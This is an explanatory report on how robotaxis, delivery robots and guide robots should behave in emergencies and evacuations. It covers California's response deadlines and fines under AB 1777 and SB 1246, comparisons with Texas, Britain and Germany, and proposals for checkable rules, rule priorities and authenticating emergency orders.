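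A parent may also want a robotaxi to enter the danger zone to collect a child. The trip would add inbound traffic and the car might get trapped, but if the robotaxi won't go, the parent may set out on foot. A parent who is driving can explain the situation to an officer at a roadblock, but a robotaxi passenger may first have to reach a support line that is as overloaded as Waymo's was on November 18.

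In the opposite case, a passenger sees danger but cannot steer away from it. KTVU reported that on July 4, a Waymo in San Francisco drove straight into lit fireworks with frightened passengers aboard. Even a car with a steering wheel may not let a passenger take over, and the passenger may be a child or someone who never learned to drive.

### Would automated traffic clear a city faster?

The main theoretical gain comes from shortening headway, the time between one car and the next passing the same point. Automated cars can react faster than people, so they could follow one another more closely. The table applies this to a hypothetical evacuation of 6,000 cars along one lane, in which human drivers keep a headway of two seconds.

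| Traffic | Average headway | Time for 6,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 2.0 s | 3 h 20 min |
| 10% automated, 1-second headway | 1.9 s | 3 h 10 min |
| 10% automated, 2.5-second headway | 2.05 s | 3 h 25 min |
| All automated, 1-second headway | 1.0 s | 1 h 40 min |

The evacuation time is halved only if every car is automated and follows closely. With one car in ten automated, the evacuation takes ten minutes less if those cars follow closely, but five minutes more if they keep a more cautious distance. One car blocking the lane for ten minutes cancels the gain in the second row.

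A simulation that assumes short headways and no stalled cars will therefore predict a large benefit, at least when most cars are automated. The blackout and the July 4 gridlock make it hard to assume that cars in today's fleets won't stall. The calculation also leaves out junctions and merges, which may limit the flow before headway does. An operator might gain more by spreading its cars over several roads or staggering their departures, neither of which would require cars to follow each other closely.

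### Moving people who have no car

Many people cannot drive themselves out of an evacuation zone. When Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, residents without cars were among those left behind. Robotaxis could pick such people up at home.

If 1,000 robotaxis each carried three people to a shelter and returned within an hour, they would move 3,000 people an hour. Sixty 50-seat buses could do the same using far less road space. The robotaxis would also have to drive back toward the evacuated area, which could be impossible if the inbound lanes had been reversed to carry traffic out.

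The remote-assistance queue would further reduce how many people the fleet could move. If stops lengthened each round trip by the same proportion as in the first row of the queue table, the fleet would move 2,100 people an hour. With the proportion in the second row, it would move 840.

Robotaxis may therefore be most useful before the roads fill up, carrying people who live far from a bus route or cannot walk to a pickup point. People who must be lifted from a bed or wheelchair will still need a human helper, and those without a smartphone will need another way to call the car.

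So far there is little evidence to support relying on these fleets. Waymo suspended its service during the blackout, the San Antonio flood and both November storms. That was probably right each time, given how the cars had been performing, but it means none of these events tested the fleet as evacuation transport.

Smith writes that he and Matt Wansley called for emergency planning that accounts for "mass dependence on AVs", overwhelmed remote workers and lost communications. He also cites a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, that recommended studying how a loss of skills or labour could affect evacuations. A city with driverless buses might have few people left who could drive a bus in an evacuation.

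The November 23 pause was a mild example of dependence on a driverless fleet. Lurie advised residents to use that Monday for errands and holiday travel before the storm arrived, but Waymo had stopped its rides at 4 a.m. that day.

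## What does the law require when emergency responders need a vehicle to move?

California law gives a robotaxi company 30 seconds to answer an emergency responder and two minutes to start directing its cars away from an emergency. It sets no deadline for moving a car that is already in the way. From July 2028, courts there can fine a company up to $10,000 for each vehicle still obstructing responders more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. Texas, Britain and Germany rely more on plans and general duties. Older rules about keeping exits clear apply to robots inside buildings.

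### California's deadlines

The first deadlines come from AB 1777, a 2024 California law whose duties began on July 1, 2026, and from regulations the California DMV adopted on April 28, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1246, on September 30, 2026. The table draws on the enacted text of SB 1246, which also sets out the AB 1777 duties, and on the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

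| Company's duty | Trigger | Time limit | Sanction | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | A responder calls | 30 seconds | Action against the permit | July 2026 |
| Answer the voice link in the car | A responder uses it | 30 seconds | Action against the permit | July 2026 |
| Direct the fleet away from an area | An official sends a geofence message | 2 minutes | Action against the permit | July 2026 |
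| Pass a notice of noncompliance to the DMV | The company receives one | 72 hours, or 24 if marked as a priority | Action against the permit | July 2026 |
| Send a technician | An official asks, or the company learns that a car is stuck and in the way | Immediately | Up to $5,000 per violation | July 2028 |
| Tell local authorities about a fleetwide failure | A substantial number of cars are stuck or likely to be | Immediately | Up to $5,000 per violation | July 2028 |
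| Stop obstructing an emergency operation | An official asks for a technician | 30 minutes | Up to $10,000 per vehicle | July 2028 |

The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. Because the law joins these powers with "or", a company could argue that being able to immobilise the car is enough, which wouldn't help responders who need it to move. If the car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Trucks of 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more need the telephone line but not the voice link.

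The 2026 duties carry no fines. The DMV can instead reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, require a person in each car, or suspend the permit. It usually has to give 30 days' notice of a suspension, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard", which was its reason for barring Waymo from freeways in November. A company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

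A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, the closest equivalent to a traffic ticket. The company must forward the notice to the DMV. One speaker in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* thought that whether the notice carried a fine mattered less than what happened next. That seems right, provided the DMV acts on the notices, because losing access to freeways would matter far more to a company with thousands of cars than a fine the size of an ordinary ticket.

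### The emergency geofence

An official can send a geofence message by any common means and describe the area by an address, a junction or coordinates. The official must state in the message how long the order will last, and officials can extend it. Agencies should arrange this in advance, because a company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the information officials need to start sending messages.

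The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, an earlier draft of the rules drew objections that it went beyond AB 1777, so the department changed it to require the company to "issue direction to its fleet". The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026), describes a stricter rule, under which cars already inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. It is unclear whether a company would break the rule if it sent the instruction on time but a car got stuck on the way out.

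A robotaxi travelling at 25 mph (11 metres per second) covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. If it met no red lights, it could start a kilometre from a shooting and arrive before the company had to act.

The law covers only the removal of driverless cars from an area. It has no provision for sending cars in to collect people, and it doesn't require an empty car on its way out to take anyone along. Officials who wanted robotaxis to help with an evacuation would have to keep the pickup points outside the area being cleared or make a separate arrangement with the company.

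### What changes in 2028

Under SB 1246, if a telephone call doesn't get the car moving and an official decides that the remote worker can't solve the problem, the company must send a local incident technician who has the authority and ability to drive the car away or tow it. A company whose cars have no steering wheel or pedals must ensure that its remote workers can move a car as directed, turn it off, or put it into neutral so that responders can push it.

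The law also addresses the overload that left dispatchers on hold during the San Francisco blackout. A company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. In the first row of the previous section's queue table, answering every request immediately would keep an average of 91 workers busy, more than the 70 assumed there. An exception applies when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, so the duty is weakest after an earthquake, when the cars may need the most help.

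Each quarter, companies will have to give the DMV records of obstructions and of their technicians' response times, and the DMV will publish summaries for each company. The April rules already require quarterly reports of miles driven and immobilisations. Together, these records should allow comparison of companies by immobilisations per mile, but not by how often their cars obstruct the responders they meet.

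### Is 30 minutes soon enough?

A car could hold up an ambulance for nearly 30 minutes without reaching the threshold, and the outcome of most emergencies is determined much sooner than that. NFPA 1710, a US standard for professional fire departments, sets a target of four minutes' travel for the first engine to reach a fire. In tests by the safety organisation UL, living rooms with modern furniture were ablaze throughout within about five minutes. In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival is usually estimated to fall by 7 to 10% for every minute without CPR or a defibrillator.

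The two blockages in Austin probably would not have reached the 30-minute threshold, since officials described them as lasting minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay in the San Francisco blackout would have counted only if an official had asked for a technician within the first ten minutes. A case from August 2025 falls almost exactly at the threshold. A driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

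Another problem is that the clock starts only when an official requests a technician, which the law suggests doing through the telephone line or the car's voice link. A dispatcher left on hold, as in the blackout, may not get to make that request. A city attorney could argue that the call itself was a request, but the company could reply that nobody had yet asked it for anything. Failing to answer within 30 seconds would still break the law, but SB 1246's fines don't cover that duty, so any penalty would have to come from the DMV.

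The threshold doesn't make shorter obstructions lawful. A company that doesn't immediately send a technician risks the $5,000 penalty from the start, and the DMV can act against its permit at any time. But if the company sends the technician promptly and the car blocks an ambulance for 29 minutes, neither fine applies.

The fines are also small beside the cost of preventing delays. If a technician costs $50 an hour, an invented figure, keeping one on duty around the clock costs $438,000 a year:

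24 × 365 × $50 = $438,000

That equals about 44 penalties at the $10,000 maximum. A company that considered only the fines would therefore hire enough people to cover one more post only if it expected dozens of long obstructions a year. The threat to its permit is a much stronger incentive.

### The dispute over SB 1246

The bill's author, Senator Dave Cortese, argued that responders "need a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail". An association of California cities complained that companies had no duty to provide help on the scene, which could leave local crews to deal with the car themselves (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). A union representing city and county workers argued that companies should not be able to shift the expense of malfunctioning technology onto local governments, according to Cortese's office.

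Opponents mostly objected to the bill's timing and the detail of its rules. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted the legislature to see how the DMV's new rules worked before adding more, and said the bill would conflict with them. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment on the April draft by the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, criticised "rigid, prescriptive rules" and preferred performance-based standards. It also said the bill would reset a two-year process that AB 1777 had begun.

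Earlier versions of the bill were much more rigid than the law. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes one that would have given responders an on-site contact within 10 minutes. Another would have required a technician to arrive within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, according to an earlier committee analysis. By May, the bill contained the one-to-five staffing ratio and a five-minute limit for clearing a car that could still drive.

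The Assembly Committee on Transportation considered a fixed arrival time unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable. It cited California's 194,547 police-reported crashes in 2023 and the 87 hours that the average Los Angeles driver lost to congestion in a year. This is a fair objection to punishing every late arrival, but a weaker one to a target that companies must meet nine times out of ten, since ambulance services work to such targets on the same roads.

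The legislature removed the ratio and the arrival times. By July 2028, the DMV must instead adopt guidelines on reasonable response times that account for factors such as traffic, fleet size and whether the car is on an evacuation route. The law already sets the kind of performance standard Reason Foundation prefers, because it requires an immediate response and lets the company decide how many people that takes.

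The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance found two other faults that the final text partly fixes. The draft required contractors to employ at least 50 technicians, which could have excluded a small towing firm nearby. The law now also allows contractors to use towing firms that already have agreements with public agencies. The draft also defined a fleetwide emergency so broadly that a problem with a few cars might have triggered a warning, and the committee feared that dispatchers would receive too many warnings. The final version requires that a "substantial number" of cars be affected but doesn't give a figure.

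The rule on who may do remote work also became much narrower. The May draft required remote assistants and technicians to hold California driving licences. The law exempts remote assistance workers and requires only remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

### Texas, city fines and federal law

Since May 28, 2026, Texas has required every company that runs driverless vehicles commercially to have a state authorisation, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The company must give the state's public safety department a first responder interaction plan, which explains how responders should deal with its vehicles. It must also certify that its vehicles obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, according to Shelby County Today's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor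 Vehicles*. Proposed rules from the public safety department would add a public telephone number and a QR code on each vehicle that links to the plan, according to Citizen Portal.

In Texas, a driverless car that stops across an ambulance's path still satisfies the requirement for a minimal risk condition. The rules set no time limit for answering a call, and a QR code helps a firefighter only if there is time to read instructions. Texas's main sanction is to restrict or withdraw the authorisation. State law also bars cities from regulating automated driving, so Austin could record its problems with robotaxis but not set its own fines for them.

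San Francisco officials have proposed local fines, but a California city generally can't create its own traffic rules unless state law allows it. SB 1246 partly addresses this by letting city attorneys sue under the state law and letting the city keep the money. It neither adds to nor reduces a city's other enforcement powers. Until July 2028, San Francisco therefore has to rely on its existing powers and on the DMV.

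Federal law limits what states can require of the vehicle itself. A state may not set its own standard for an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal safety standard already covers, unless the two standards are identical. The legal blog Inside Global Tech suggests this could invalidate California's requirement for a voice link. An earlier version of SB 1246 would have had the highway patrol approve override systems. The transportation committee had the same concern about that version, and the final law dropped the highway patrol's role.

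The federal preemption challenge to the voice-link requirement looks fairly weak for now, because no federal safety standard covers how responders talk to a driverless car, but it would become stronger if NHTSA adopted one. State rules on staffing, telephone lines and geofences are less open to challenge, because states have traditionally controlled traffic and licensing. NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, but it does not direct traffic, and a recall comes too late to help a blocked ambulance.

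### Britain and Germany

The general standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is that the government's safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys when nobody in the car is in charge, regulators can fine companies, and police can stop and seize vehicles. Most of the system is not due to start until the second half of 2027. Passenger services that start earlier need a permit, and the authority must consult the emergency services likely to be affected before granting it.

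Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a named person, the technical supervisor, to be able to switch off a car's driving system and approve manoeuvres it proposes. When the car enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must, without undue delay, contact the passengers and begin any measures needed for road safety. German traffic law also requires everyone to make way immediately for a vehicle using blue lights and a siren. A human driver who fails to leave a corridor for emergency vehicles in a motorway jam faces a fine of at least €200 and a one-month driving ban, which has no obvious equivalent for a driverless car.

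California's limits are easier to enforce, since a telephone log can show whether a company answered within 30 seconds. But a company can answer on time and still leave its car in the road. Germany's vaguer duty also covers what the supervisor does about the stopped car, though a court would have to decide how much delay was too much.

### Robots in buildings and on pavements

The rules on exit routes predate robots and make no exception for them. US workplace safety regulations require exit routes to be unobstructed and prohibit placing equipment in them, even temporarily. England's fire safety law requires whoever is responsible for the premises to keep emergency routes and exits clear. These duties fall mainly on the employer or building manager, so a hospital can be at fault when a delivery robot stalls in a doorway, even if the manufacturer's software caused the stall.

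Read literally, the US rule could keep a robot out of any corridor that leads to an exit. The Life Safety Code, a model code that US hospitals follow, has a more practical rule for wheeled equipment. Carts in use may stand in a corridor if they leave at least 1.52 metres clear and the hospital's fire plan covers moving them in an emergency. In a corridor 2.44 metres wide, one robot 0.6 metres wide would leave 1.84 metres. Two abreast would leave 1.24 metres and break the rule. The rule was written for carts that a nurse can push aside, so a plan for robots also needs to specify who will move one whose wheels have locked.

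Laws on pavement delivery robots cover emergencies in less detail. Florida's law gives the robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian, forbids it to interfere unreasonably with pedestrians or traffic, and requires a label with the owner's contact details. It has no equivalent of California's requirement to answer within 30 seconds or its emergency geofence. Under a law like Florida's, police who found a delivery robot in the middle of an armed standoff would have to approach it to read the owner's phone number.

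Robot safety standards concentrate on injuries from contact. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, and ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, cover hazards such as collisions and crushing, for which stopping is usually the right response. Neither appears to include a rule for where a robot should go when a fire alarm sounds. A building manager who wants robots out of the corridors before people get there has to put that requirement in the purchase contract and the fire plan.

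## What behaviour should be specified?

In an emergency, a machine should first clear the route that evacuees or emergency responders need, and then stop where they can get past it. The rule "stop when unsure" is incomplete because it leaves out where to stop. Good evidence supports keeping machines out of the way, but any exact time limit is a matter of judgement, as is whether to use guide robots at all.

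### How to write a checkable rule

A building manager who writes "robots must not obstruct exits" into a purchase contract has a rule that is hard to test, because it doesn't say what starts the duty or how long the robot has. A checkable rule has a condition, an action, a time limit and any exceptions. For a delivery robot it might read:

*When the general fire alarm sounds, the robot leaves the exit route and parks in a marked bay within 20 seconds, unless people block its way, in which case it stops against the wall and outside any doorway.*

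The 20-second limit is based on how soon people start moving. In the quickest office drill in Lovreglio and Kuligowski's database, they took 28 seconds on average, and some presumably left sooner. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers at most 20 metres in 20 seconds, so the building needs a bay within 20 metres of every point on the robot's rounds.

Developers already write traffic rules partly in this form. *SafeAuto* (2025), which describes a driving system built on a large AI model, turns each rule into a condition that requires or bans an action such as "stop", "park" or "yield". The listed actions don't specify a place, so stopping in a junction and stopping at the kerb would both count as "stop". *Mind the Gaps* (2025) proposes writing rules in restricted English that both people and vehicles can read, starting with the British Highway Code's rules for junctions. A fire chief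 could then check the same text that the car's software uses.

### Temporal logic and the missing deadline

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, used language models to translate Virginia's driving laws into it. Their version of the law on making way has this structure:

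always [(*A* and not *O*) → eventually (*S* and (*S* until (not *A* or *O*)))]

*A* means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with its lights and siren on, *O* that an officer is directing traffic, and *S* that the car has stopped at the edge of the road, clear of any junction. The "until" here does not require the emergency vehicle ever to pass, so the car remains stopped if nothing releases it.

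The formula has a loophole because "eventually" sets no deadline. A car could block an ambulance for ten minutes, pull over after the ambulance has found another route, and still comply. Signal temporal logic, a related notation, can close the loophole with a time window such as "eventually, within seven seconds". It can also measure how badly a car broke a rule.

Saha and colleagues checked each translation by taking a short sequence of events that broke the formula and having people judge whether it also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 laws. This test can catch a formula that forbids lawful driving, but it can miss one that is too lenient, such as one with no deadline. Four language models produced translations with the same meaning for only a quarter of the laws, so someone who knows the law still needs to read the translations.

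### Requirements for three machines

The table sets out minimum requirements, and its last column lists the support for each action. All the time limits are judgements, although calculations informed some of them. For example, the two-second limit for making way comes from the earlier case of an ambulance 6.8 seconds behind a car that needs 4.6 seconds to reach the kerb.

| Machine | Condition | Action | Time limit | Exception | Support for the action |
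|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide robot | Alarm sounds, and it knows its position and a clear route | Guide people without hiding the exit signs | Start in 5 s | Staff or responders direct otherwise | Judgement |
| Guide robot | It loses its position or route | Show that it is out of service and move aside | 2 s to show it | Stay still if moving could hit someone | Judgement, based on evidence of overtrust |
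| Service robot | Alarm sounds | Leave the exit route and park in a bay | 20 s | Way blocked: stop against the wall, outside any doorway | Evidence from crowd flow |
| Driverless vehicle | Emergency vehicle approaches | Clear its path, then stop parallel to the lane | Start in 2 s | No room, or an officer directs otherwise | Evidence from incidents |
| Driverless vehicle | Officer signals stop or blocks the lane | Stop until released | Start braking in 1 s | Moving is the only way to avoid a collision | Evidence from incidents |
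| Driverless vehicle | It has stopped near responders | Show on the outside that it will stay still | 2 s | None | Responders' reports |
| Driverless vehicle | Passenger asks to get out | Stop in a safe place and unlock | 60 s | No safe place within reach | Judgement |

### Stop, or clear the route?

Advice to human drivers already includes the missing clause about where to stop. *Achtung Blaulicht!*, a leaflet from the interior ministry of Lower Saxony, Germany, tells drivers who are in doubt to stop parallel to the traffic, so that the back of the car does not stick out into the corridor for rescue vehicles. The Highway Code's *Emergency and incident support vehicles* advises against stopping before the brow of a hill, a bend or a narrow section of road.

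The right response also depends on what the machine is unsure about. If it can't tell whether somebody is in its path, it should stop at once. But if it can't tell where a siren is heading or which traffic rule applies, it can usually still get out of the lane. A driverless vehicle should then move slowly to the nearest place where it can stop and leave about three metres clear, enough for a fire engine. Indoors, a robot should head for a bay or the wall, because stopping in a doorway would narrow the exit.

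A vehicle must also avoid getting stuck where it stops. Two days before the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's transport agency wrote to the California DMV about driverless cars that had come too close to an emergency scene (SFMTA, 2025). The companies then said the cars could not move because responders or their equipment were too close. A car should therefore stop far enough back to turn around or reverse out.

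Responders also need to know that a stopped car will stay stopped. SFMTA described an overturned car near a freeway on-ramp, with people injured and as many as five or six driverless cars lined up nearby. Firefighters could not tell from outside whether the cars would move, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients. The DMV had proposed an outside indicator for this but dropped it after the industry objected. A light is a much smaller burden than posting a firefighter beside every car, provided it shows what the car will do and not just whether its software is on.

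### Red lights and kerbs

In Germany, a driver may enter a junction on red to let an ambulance through, but has to take great care. In *Kollision bei Grünlicht mit berechtigtem Rotlichtfahrer* (LG München I, 2022), a Munich court ruled on a driver who was waiting at a red light with an ambulance directly behind him, drove into the junction and collided with a taxi that had a green light. The court accepted that he could enter on red, but he had driven at about 20 km/h and ended up nearly 19 metres past the stop line, much further than the ambulance needed. It assigned 75% of the liability to his side. The taxi's side bore the rest, because the taxi driver had seen the ambulance and should have expected other cars in the junction.

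One witness remembered the first car standing still and another thought it had moved at walking pace, but an expert's reconstruction contradicted both. A driverless vehicle's log could settle such a dispute. A court could weigh the vehicle's speed and distance as it would a human driver's, although there would be no driver to sue. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable even without fault, so the fleet's owner and insurer would probably pay first and might then try to recover the money from the developer.

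British rules are stricter. According to the motoring article *Fine mess*, a driver may pass a red light to make way for an emergency vehicle only if a uniformed police officer directs them to. Otherwise, the emergency vehicle has to find its own way through. A developer therefore needs a different rule for each country.

Where the law allows a car to cross the line, a reasonable rule would require it to check for cross traffic and pedestrians first, then go no faster than 5 km/h and no more than one car length past the line. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car stops in about a quarter of a metre from 5 km/h and almost four metres from 20 km/h, not counting the distance it covers before braking.

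Mounting the pavement is more contentious. When the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on automated vehicles, 70 of 124 respondents said the vehicles should be able to mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle. Several wanted this only at low speed, and one transport body suggested a limit of about 5 km/h. But in a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 of 35 people said automated vehicles should never do it. One pointed out that deaf and blind people might not know that an emergency vehicle was nearby.

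A ban on driving onto the pavement to let an ambulance past is the better default until a developer has shown that its vehicles can reliably detect people there. Pedestrians on the pavement have no reason to expect a car, and the ambulance may have another way past. London's Metropolitan Police wanted the software to always obey the law and a person in charge of the vehicle to decide on any exceptions, but a robotaxi has no such person.

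### Putting the rules in order

A car that crosses a road marking to make way for an ambulance breaks one rule to obey another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a way to settle such conflicts in advance, which they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule gives an outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for example, can count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

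A rulebook ranks rules by priority. If the ranking is complete, the software compares two manoeuvres on the top rule and moves down to the next rule only if they tie. No manoeuvre is ruled out, because sometimes every option is bad and the car must choose the least bad one.

In an invented example, a robotaxi with a passenger is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it. The crosswalk just beyond the stop line is empty, and a pedestrian is standing at the corner. The robotaxi can wait, roll forward onto the crosswalk and out of the ambulance's path, or cut the corner past the pedestrian. Its rules could be ranked in two ways. Both rankings put keeping 1.5 metres from people on foot first, but they differ in whether making way for the ambulance or obeying the red light comes next.

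| Manoeuvre | Shortfall in clearance | Ambulance delay | Distance past the line | Rank if the ambulance comes second | Rank if the red light comes second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 20 s | 0 m | 2 | 1 |
| Roll forward | 0 m | 2 s | 4 m | 1 | 2 |
| Cut the corner | 0.5 m | 0 s | 8 m | 3 | 3 |

German law roughly corresponds to the first order and British law to the second. The passenger's own delay ranks last in both and makes no difference here. If one of the manoeuvres put the passenger in danger, a safety rule at the top would apply.

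Cutting the corner comes last in both orders even though it delays the ambulance least. Adding up weighted scores doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the car gets one penalty point for each second of delay and each metre past the line, and ten for each metre of missing clearance. Waiting then scores 20 points and cutting the corner 13, so the car would pass close to the pedestrian instead of waiting. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, also object that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and are easy to misinterpret.

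A strict order also has a weakness, because a tiny difference can decide the outcome. If rolling forward left only 1.49 metres to the pedestrian, both orders would favour waiting, and the ambulance would be delayed by 18 seconds because of a difference of one centimetre. Halder and colleagues round scores into steps so that ordinary optimisation software can handle them. Steps of, say, ten centimetres could also make such a small difference count as a tie.

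A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. In the example, neither waiting nor rolling forward would then be better, and the developer could choose either. Censi and colleagues value this freedom for details that don't matter, but ideally they would like national regulation, based on public debate, to set the priorities between conflicting rules.

Regulation is particularly important here because companies have a financial reason to prefer waiting. The Munich case shows what a collision in the junction can cost, whereas a delayed patient may never be able to prove that a particular car affected the outcome. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault takes priority over avoiding other collisions. That may be fair to other road users, but it also protects the company.

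### Fixed rules or learned judgement?

Fixed rules let firefighters learn what a car will do and let investigators show that it broke a rule. SFMTA complained that California's permit applications rely too much on general descriptions of how cars handle responders. London's transport authority, however, told the Law Commissions that automated vehicles should make judgement calls in unusual situations, as human drivers do. Halder and colleagues note that listing every possible conflict between rules in advance is often unmanageable.

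A question in *DriveCombo* describes a siren and flashing lights but gives no instruction to pull over, so a model has to infer the duty to do so. The answer key marks accelerating as wrong because it obstructs the ambulance. That is usually right, but in a lane lined with parked cars, speeding up to reach the next gap may be the quickest way to make room. A fixed ban on accelerating would prevent this, while learned software might handle it well but also accelerate when it shouldn't.

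It makes sense to specify the result and let learned software choose the manoeuvre. For example, the table of requirements includes a clear path and a stop parallel to the lane, but not how to steer. Censi and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which a car could learn from local driving how much room to leave around an obstacle, while fixed safety rules keep the highest priority.

### Whose order wins?

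Suppose an emergency geofence requires a robotaxi to leave a district, its passenger wants to continue home, and a remote assistance worker sees an open road through the car's cameras and confirms the route. An officer ahead then raises a hand. The car should stop for the officer, who can see a hazard that the others can't, such as a hose across the road.

In a workable order of priority, the car should first avoid hitting people, then obey responders at the scene, the geofence, the remote worker and finally the passenger's choice of destination. Once a responder releases the car, the geofence applies again. If two responders give conflicting signals, the car should obey the one telling it to stop until they agree.

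This order is a judgement, and California law doesn't settle it. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces the state's definition of an emergency response official, which includes dispatchers, police officers and first responders but doesn't rank them. The law also requires that remote workers be able to stop or move a car for an official, which suggests that the workers' role is to carry out officials' instructions.

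The evidence for putting responders first comes from incidents on public roads. SFMTA reported that driverless cars often pull around officers who are trying to close a lane. During escorts for dignitaries, a motorcycle officer had to park directly in front of each car to keep it still. Driverless cars should therefore treat an officer or police vehicle blocking a lane as an order to stop, even if their software recognises no gesture.

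A car should be able to refuse an order to move if it detects somebody in the way, because an officer may not see a child in front of the bumper. It should immediately announce the refusal through its speaker, and a responder should be able to override it after checking that nobody is there. Otherwise, a false detection would leave the car blocking the road.

### Telling false orders from true ones

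A false geofence message could clear robotaxis from a neighbourhood while people were trying to leave. California's law does not specify how a company should check that such a message is genuine.

The company should check an order more carefully when a false one could do more harm. An order to avoid an area is fairly easy to reverse, so the company should obey first and check afterwards. An order to open the doors, hand over manual control or cross a red light could get someone hurt, so the company should check before obeying.

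Digital signatures would remove much of the conflict between speed and security, because software can check a signature in a fraction of a second. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has proposed authenticating messages in the national Emergency Alert System. DAS (2026), an alerting company, supports digital signatures for messages in the newer format and checks based on the sender's role for older ones. Driverless fleets could do the same, and officials and companies could exchange keys during the set-up period that California already requires.

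But a dispatcher from a neighbouring county may not have a signing key. The company could obey an unsigned order to avoid an area for five minutes while its staff call the dispatch centre on a number they already have. A single hoax would then keep the cars away for only five minutes. Staff would have to confirm any further unsigned message about the same area before extending the order, so that a hoaxer couldn't keep the cars away indefinitely. This could delay a genuine extension, but only if the dispatch centre had still not answered.

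### A guide robot that is lost

A guide robot that has lost its position should stop leading and make this obvious. People may keep following a faulty robot that only hesitates or falls silent, so it should lower its arms, turn off its guiding lights, and move to the wall if it can do so safely. It should also display and speak a message such as "Out of service. Use the exit signs", though this message has not yet been tested. The robot should stay out of service until a member of staff resets it, because volunteers in the mock fire followed a supposedly broken robot once it lit up again.

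A robot should lead people only when it is clearly more reliable than people using the signs, and a robot with an 80% chance of being right may not meet that standard. Suppose that 80% of people would find the exit without it. If 50 people choose independently, about ten go the wrong way. If all 50 follow the robot, there is a one-in-five chance that they all go the wrong way. The average number who go the wrong way is the same, but the worst case is much worse with the robot, so it should be withdrawn.

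### Should buildings use guide robots at all?

Zhou, Hunt and Bode prefer robots to keep out of the way. Their position is persuasive for a building with good signs and enough trained staff, because exit signs cannot get lost and staff can check the toilets, help people into evacuation chairs and argue with anyone who refuses to leave. The main experiments compared guide robots with one another, so they cannot show that a robot gets more people out than better signs or more staff would.

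Robots may still help with things that signs and staff do badly. An ordinary sign keeps pointing to a stairwell even when the stairwell is full of smoke. A large hotel may have only a few staff at night, and they should not have to enter a smoky corridor to wake guests. A robot on each floor could go from door to door and get people moving sooner. But spoken announcements and signs with changeable arrows might do much of this more cheaply.

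Until someone compares these options directly, an evacuation plan should work with every robot switched off. Guide robots can then supplement alarms, signs and staff, but should not replace any of them.

### Withdraw the fleet or keep it running?

Withdrawing a whole fleet early can strand people without cars, so a company could withdraw only part of it. In the blackout example where robotaxis need help after every two minutes of driving, waiting for remote workers cut the number of people that 1,000 robotaxis could move from 3,000 an hour to 840.

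If the company parked 650 of the cars, the other 350 would wait only for the 30 seconds that each answer takes:

350 × 3 × 2 ÷ 2.5 = 840 people per hour

The smaller fleet would move just as many people, because the number of remote workers limits both fleets, and it would put 650 fewer cars on the road that could block it. A company should therefore cut its fleet to the number its staff can support before a queue forms, and reserve the cars still in service for people who have no other way out.

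This assumes that the cars can handle the conditions. If they cannot cope with floodwater or smoke, the company should withdraw them all, and the city will need buses. When a forecast gives enough notice, the company should announce the last rides several hours ahead and finish trips already under way.

### People with disabilities and trapped passengers

Guide robots must give every instruction with both sound and a visible signal, so that blind and deaf evacuees can follow it. The nearest exit may be a staircase, so a robot leading a wheelchair user must be able to take them along a step-free route or to a protected refuge. If it takes them to a refuge, it must tell staff or firefighters that somebody is waiting there. Robots that park near doors must leave enough width for a wheelchair, even if people on foot could get past with less.

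Once a driverless vehicle has stopped, passengers should be able to open the doors from the inside, even if the battery is flat or the connection is down. The doors should stay locked from the outside unless a passenger or responder releases them, because the danger may be a person trying to get in. Some passengers, such as young children, could walk into traffic, so the car should warn them aloud and connect them to a person, but it should not keep them locked in during a fire.

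A wheelchair user may need a ramp and space to unfold it, as well as an open door. The car should allow for this when it chooses where to stop.

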